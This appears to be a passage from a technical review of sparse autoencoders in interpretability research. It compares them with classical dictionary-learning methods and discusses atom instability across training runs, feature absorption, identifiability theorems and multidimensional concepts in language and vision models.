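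Choi and colleagues' results on larger dictionaries still independently support the claim about wrong directions. Their SAEs did well on the smallest dictionary with equally common atoms, which needed about 60% of the available dimensions. By this measure alone, Gemma should be easier still, so SAEs should do well on it. Rare features and correlations could make it much harder, and we couldn't tell from any existing comparison on Gemma.

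### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A TopK SAE, the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), DB-KSVD and DL-FISTA should all learn dictionaries from the same activations. The MP-SAE is useful because it infers codes like DB-KSVD but updates atoms by gradient descent, like an ordinary SAE. Each method should learn one dictionary with non-negative codes and one with signed codes, and get the same number of tuning trials.

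Pythia-160M would suit the test. With 4,096 atoms, raising k from 20 to 80 increases the ratio of needed to available dimensions from 0.28 to 0.82, so a single model covers both easy and hard problems. The training sets should range from about 10,000 to 10 million activations, which at k = 40 gives each atom about 100 to 100,000 uses on average. A second set of runs should give every method equal computing time instead of equal data.

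The comparison then needs to test every dictionary with every encoder, using the same k and sign rule throughout. The encoders are matching pursuit, OMP, FISTA with its output cut to k atoms and refitted by least squares, and a new one-pass encoder trained while the atoms stay fixed. The main measure should be the error on held-out activations. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which the audit of SAEBench found most reliable, could be a second measure.

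With three values of k, four amounts of data and five seeds, this comes to 480 dictionaries at equal data. Most would take little compute to train. Nelson and colleagues needed about four hours to train a TopK SAE on 512 million Pythia activations, so training one on 10 million would take about five minutes.

The same runs on planted data would show whether low error means correct atoms. The nested features of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are a good starting point. Their method decides which features are active by drawing correlated normal variables, one per feature, and applying a threshold to each so that the feature occurs at its chosen frequency. Related features should also have similar directions, and the activations should include noise. One version should have as many atoms as features and another should have fewer, because matching pursuit may do well in the first and badly in the second.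 The true dictionary with exact codes and a trained SAE with its atoms shuffled would serve as controls to check the measures.

| Result | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| With a shared solver, all dictionaries reach the same error, and all contain the planted atoms | SAEs learn dictionaries as well as classical methods do |
| Errors are equal, but only the classical dictionaries contain the planted atoms | Low error can hide wrong atoms, and a tie on real activations says little about them |
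| The SAE does worse with a one-pass encoder but equally well with a shared solver | The problem is the amortisation gap, and replacing the encoder is enough |
| The SAE does worse with every encoder, even with plenty of data and computing time | SAE training produces worse atoms |
| The MP-SAE matches DB-KSVD, and the ordinary SAE does worse | Poor inference during training harms the atoms, and gradient descent is not to blame |
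| All methods fail with few uses per atom and improve together as data grows | Earlier failures on large dictionaries came from lack of data |
| The classical lead disappears when all codes are non-negative | The advantage came from signed codes |
| All methods miss the planted atoms but reach a lower error than the true dictionary | The objective favours other atoms, and better optimisation won't help |

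Several of these could be true at different values of k. The image results suggest that the methods nearly tie at k = 20 and that classical sparse coding is clearly ahead at k = 80, though part of that lead would disappear if both methods followed the same sign rules.

A small part of the experiment needs almost no training. The SAEs from SAEBench are public, and DB-KSVD can relearn its smaller Gemma dictionary in minutes at k = 20. Running matching pursuit with both dictionaries on the same Gemma activations would compare their atoms, which Valentin and colleagues did only for images. Karvonen and colleagues also saved TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms partway through training, including after 5 million tokens, about twice as much data as DB-KSVD used. These checkpoints would slightly understate what an SAE can learn from so little data, because the learning rate falls to its final value only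 at the end of the full run.

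## What the results mean for the sparse-coding view of interpretability

SAEs have several well-known faults. They show feature absorption and feature splitting, separate training runs learn different sets of atoms, and probes on their codes don't beat probes on raw activations.

The meaning of these faults depends on how well SAEs solve the dictionary learning problem. If their solutions are close to optimal, the faults come from how the problem is formulated. Either activations aren't sparse sums of meaningful directions, or minimising error under a sparsity limit is a poor way to find those directions. If their solutions are far from optimal, the faults may come from poor optimisation, and the sparse-coding model hasn't yet been tested fairly. Valentin and colleagues' conclusion suggests that the formulation is at fault, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the SAEs.

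Replacing an SAE with a perfect solver might fix some of its faults but not others. We can sometimes work out from theory whether a particular fault would remain, even though nobody knows how far SAEs are from the optimum.

### Whether a solver can be too strong

A perfect solver might also extract features that the model itself can't access. Bricken and colleagues raised this concern about iterative methods in 2023 as a reason for choosing an SAE. Exact sparse inference is NP-hard, and a language model certainly isn't solving an NP-hard problem at every layer. An SAE's encoder has nearly the same structure as the model's feed-forward layers, so they expected it to read features about as well as the model does.

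NP-hardness is a weak basis for this worry, because practical solvers don't solve the exact problem either. OMP can need little more arithmetic than the encoder, but it works in steps, each of which depends on the previous ones. Whether the worry holds therefore depends on how many such steps the model can perform after the layer in question.

The model that Bricken and colleagues studied had a single layer, so its activations reached the next-token scores through essentially linear maps. Their argument is strongest for this model.

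O'Neill and colleagues reply that the restriction is too tight for larger models, whose activations emerge from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. As stated, this reply concerns the wrong layers, because the rounds before a layer determine how complicated its features can be, while only later rounds can decode them. O'Neill and colleagues took activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, so about three remained. Even a few layers might be enough, since a few rounds of greedy search achieved most of OMP's gain over the encoder in the expander SAE experiments.

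O'Neill and colleagues also point to the high interpretability scores of their two-layer encoder, but those scores don't show that the model uses the atoms.

An experiment on the model itself could settle the question. Researchers would look for pairs of activations that give an atom the same encoder score, but where the solver finds the atom active in only one and attributes the other score to overlap with other atoms. For a December atom, the pair might come from a text set in December and a text about Christmas in July. If the model's later layers respond to the two activations in the different ways that the atom's meaning predicts, then the model uses the same distinction as the solver, whereas similar responses would mean that it doesn't.

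The experiment would have to copy each activation into an unrelated text and change nothing else, because attention could otherwise bring in the same information from other words. Bricken and colleagues note that dictionary learning doesn't use an atom's effect on the model's output, so that effect can serve as an independent check.

### Different runs, different atoms

If SAEs found the true features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the atoms of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings paired it with the same atom and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

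For a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 atoms were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the atoms in one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, while the average was 0.72.

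Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima. This leaves open whether a better solver would help. A good enough solver would make the runs agree if some optima are better than others, but if they are equally good, the objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a run on a full dataset and a run on a random part of it converge to the same atoms under four conditions. Both runs must minimise the same objective, both samples must represent the same data as they grow, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the atoms. Paulo and Belrose's runs shared the objective and the data, so they must have disagreed because training didn't approach the best solution or because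 that solution isn't unique.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how agreement grows with data. They trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and matched their atoms to those of an SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared atom.

| Training activations | Shared atoms, BatchTopK | Shared atoms, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
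| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Loss recovered was already close to its final value at 5 million, but almost none of the BatchTopK atoms matched then. DB-KSVD's error also levelled off early, and these results suggest that its atoms could still have been far from settled at that point.

The percentages in the table may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched atoms have the same position in both dictionaries. That would almost never happen unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

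### What the unstable atoms have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and k = 64. For every atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With up to 10 billion training tokens, the unstable share fell to about 8% and levelled off, so more training alone won't eliminate unstable atoms.

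Individual unstable atoms matter little. They activate on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and respond mostly to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones, more than enough to offset the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable atoms still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

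The unstable atoms differ from run to run, but together they cover much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides a shared low-dimensional region differently. To test this, they planted 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The atoms for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A perfect solver could have the same trouble, because many combinations of 20 directions in a plane add up to the same point.

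On GPT-2, the shared region has many more dimensions than a plane. The unstable atoms have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they occupy) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable atoms. Some of that difference would appear even with random directions, because there are only about a fifth as many unstable atoms as stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may not explain every unstable atom.

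The type of SAE matters too. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable atoms, but one with about as many active atoms as the TopK SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. An SAE with fewer unstable atoms therefore isn't necessarily closer to the best reconstruction. Perhaps the L1 penalty favors one code among several that are equally good under a fixed k.

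The large stable group is some evidence for the sparse-coding view. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable atoms disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score well. So stable atoms seem to depend on structure the language model learned in training.

### When the solution is unique

Nelson and colleagues ask what would guarantee a unique solution. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data would learn almost the same atoms and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms.

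Sharing a dictionary doesn't guarantee that two encoders will use the same atoms for an activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but uses different atoms for some activations. For example, if a dictionary has two copies of every atom, an encoder could use either copy. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, so it doesn't support the abstract's broader claim that theory shows SAEs to be highly unstable.

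They also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if four conditions hold.

1. Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε.
2. If we pool the atoms from any two codes that occur in the data, every weighted sum of the pooled atoms has nearly the same length as its list of coefficients.
3. Any atom can be the only one that two codes share, and any two atoms can appear in separate codes that have no atoms in common.
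4. The coefficients in each support vary freely enough to fill a region with some volume, instead of lying on a curve or surface.

The disagreement between the two SAEs then shrinks to zero as ε does, if everything else stays fixed. The second condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property because it covers only combinations that occur in practice, which also makes it possible to estimate from data.

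Real activations are far from meeting the first condition. On Pythia-160M, the SAEs left about 15 to 18% of the activations' squared length unexplained, and the theorem as stated doesn't specify how much disagreement an error of that size allows.

Nested features violate the third condition. If every text that activates a labrador atom also activates a dog atom, two codes that share the labrador atom also share the dog atom. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee recovery of a general concept together with its special cases.

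The second condition also fails to some degree, but training can reduce the failure. For each activation, Nelson and colleagues took the 2k atoms with the highest scores and measured how far the eigenvalues of the atoms' inner-product matrix were from 1. The mean squared deviation was 0.183 for an ordinary signed SAE on Pythia-160M and fell to 0.114 when they added this deviation to the training loss as a penalty. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.10.

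With that penalty, OMP's codes for two runs shared about 26 of their 40 atoms, up from 23, while the codes from the SAEs' own encoders shared about 28, down from 31. Overlap between atoms that are active together is therefore one source of ambiguous codes, but even when the penalty reduced it almost to the random level, about a third of the atoms in OMP's codes still differed between runs.

Recovery is also harder when the true atoms are similar. When Nelson and colleagues planted clusters of atoms instead of purely random ones, agreement between the supports from their best encoder fell from 0.997 to 0.873, even without noise. If related concepts have similar directions in a language model, some disagreement between runs is likely even with a much better encoder.

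### What the best atoms look like

A unique optimum could still be the wrong dictionary. Dorrell analyses the optimal solutions for squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative codes and no encoder, so the analysis describes what a perfect solver would find.

One of the conditions relates the angle between two atoms to when they are active. It uses atom 2's relative deviation on each activation, which is its coefficient minus its average coefficient over the whole dataset, divided by that average. This deviation is −1 whenever atom 2 is off. In an optimal dictionary, the negative of the cosine between the two atoms has to lie within the range of these deviations over the activations for which atom 1 is off.

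Suppose atom 1 represents dogs and atom 2 represents labradors. Whenever the dog atom is off, the labrador atom is off too, so the range contains only −1. The cosine between the two atoms would then have to be 1, making them identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general atom and a separate atom for a special case that is active only when the general one is.

Suppose the dog atom and the labrador atom are perpendicular, and a text about labradors has a coefficient of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A single atom halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a coefficient of 1.41, which lowers the L1 penalty and uses one fewer non-zero coefficient. The dog atom then needs to activate only for other dogs, which is known as feature absorption.

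The calculation holds even if the activations are just sparse sums. The optimum would still merge the dog and labrador directions if both were real features of the model, so this kind of absorption is a fault of the objective.

Splitting also follows from the lower sparsity penalty. Whenever an activation uses two different atoms, one new atom pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty. If the dictionary could grow without limit, an optimal solution would give every distinct direction in the data its own atom, apart from activations too close to the bias to be worth encoding. The objective doesn't fix the number of concepts, so the dictionary's size partly determines which concepts it contains.

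Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 atoms. This is weaker evidence of optimality than the number of pairs suggests. If the labrador and dog atoms are perpendicular, the pair passes as long as the labrador atom activates once without the dog atom, with a coefficient at least as large as the labrador atom's average over all tokens. For an atom active on 0.2% of tokens, that average is about a five-hundredth of its typical strength when active.

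### A direct test of the model

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about nested features. They derive testable predictions from the sparse-coding model. They assume that there is a true dictionary of M atoms that satisfies a version of the restricted isometry property, and that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of those atoms with non-negative coefficients.

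Their main theorem concerns a learned dictionary with only m atoms, fewer than the true number. Order the true atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active. If atoms don't always occur together and their coefficients vary enough, the learned dictionary recovers atom i when

pᵢ ≥ C(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M),

where C doesn't depend on m or M. The theorem doesn't require an optimal SAE, only one whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size and sparsity. The encoder swaps suggest a factor of about 1.5 relative to the best codes for the SAE's own dictionary. The factor relative to the best dictionary is unknown.

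The theorem guarantees the recovery of few atoms. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number is proportional to √m, where m is the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, √m is 128. If frequency falls more slowly, as in a Zipf distribution, the guaranteed number barely grows until m is close to M. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the theorem probably understates what SAEs can do.

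They tested three predictions with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms. The activations came from two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

The first prediction was that common atoms should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both texts. They shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, whereas principal components, a standard set of directions that depends heavily on the data, had a median overlap of 1%.

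Finally, large dictionaries should contain both general atoms and atoms for special cases. On labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms had the best recovery at every level. The next table shows what share of texts with each two-letter beginning activated the atom that best detects texts beginning with "a".

| Atoms in dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
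|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The general atom developed holes in the medium-sized dictionary, but they disappeared in the largest one. The smaller SAEs used a k of 32, while the largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs a k of 128, the holes didn't appear.

This suggests how their results can fit with Dorrell's. Merging two atoms always lowers the L1 penalty on a code that uses both. With a fixed k that is large enough for the true code, using one fewer atom brings no benefit, so the general atom can stay active. Absorption may therefore result from too strict a sparsity setting and isn't necessarily evidence against sparse coding. But nobody knows the right k for a language model, and Peng and colleagues have yet to test their predictions on a language model's activations.

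### Concepts with more than one dimension

Another possibility is that many concepts aren't single directions. Fel, Kowal and Byun give the example of a tree, which can vary in size, species and season, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire. Their method divides the dictionary into blocks of atoms. The basic version computes a coefficient for every atom, keeps the few blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest, and sets the rest to zero. The atoms within an active block can combine freely, so a block can represent a plane or a larger subspace.

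A better solver wouldn't help an SAE represent concepts that vary continuously. Suppose a model represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle, with all orientations equally common, and an SAE can use only one atom in each code to represent it. With eight evenly spaced atoms and the best possible codes, the average squared error is 5.0%. It falls to 1.3% with 16 atoms and 0.3% with 32. Adding atoms always reduces the error, so the concept keeps splitting into more atoms as the dictionary grows. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so even a perfect solver could return different atoms in every run.

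Fel and colleagues report a similar case in InceptionV1, an older image model. Each neuron and SAE atom responds to a limited range of curve orientations, while one block follows the whole rotation smoothly. They also trained blocks of 16 atoms on DINOv3, a recent image model. Across 32,000 blocks, the average concept used two to four dimensions, and few blocks used more than four.

These numbers come from a method that looks for multidimensional concepts. A block could also combine several one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. The result may not carry over to language, since Fel and colleagues suggest that it reflects the three-dimensional scenes in the images.

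The stability results above can't rule out multidimensional concepts. If a dictionary covers a plane with four or more evenly spaced atoms, each atom lies within 45 degrees of an atom in any other such dictionary. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.707, just above the usual threshold. Atoms that divide up a plane arbitrarily would therefore count as stable for Gerasimov and colleagues and as persistent for Peng and colleagues.

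Peng and colleagues respond that ordinary atoms can produce curved shapes if their coefficients are correlated. In their SAEs, small sets of atoms formed such shapes for dates and colours. Four atoms spaced 90 degrees apart in a plane, with at most two active at a time, can describe every point on a circle exactly. Good reconstruction is therefore consistent with both views, though Fel and colleagues report that blocks describe the activations of image models more compactly.

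Researchers could test stability more strictly by learning several dictionaries with a strong solver, selecting those with equal error, and matching their atoms at a cosine threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.7. If most atoms still matched, single directions would be a good description of the concepts. If only the subspaces matched, the concepts would probably have several dimensions.

Mencattini and colleagues keep single directions but question the assumption that activations can be treated separately. An image model produces one activation for each patch of an image, and an SAE's loss treats every patch on its own. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not favour one atom that covers a whole staircase over several that cover scattered pieces of it. Yet in DINOv2, neighbouring patches predict a patch's activation better than other patches from the same image do. Mencattini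 and colleagues cite a similar argument about language models, where token order matters.

Their Spatial-SAE divides each code into a smooth part and a local part. The training loss penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches and leaves the local part to represent edges and small objects. On synthetic data, Spatial-SAE recovered the planted concepts better than ordinary SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. The data had the smooth and local structure that the method assumes, which gave it an advantage.

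On DINOv2, the Spatial-SAE's atoms matched concepts better than those of all four types of ordinary SAE, but its reconstructions were worse, mainly in fine detail. Using a stronger solver for the ordinary loss would target lower error but would still do nothing to discourage splitting a concept.
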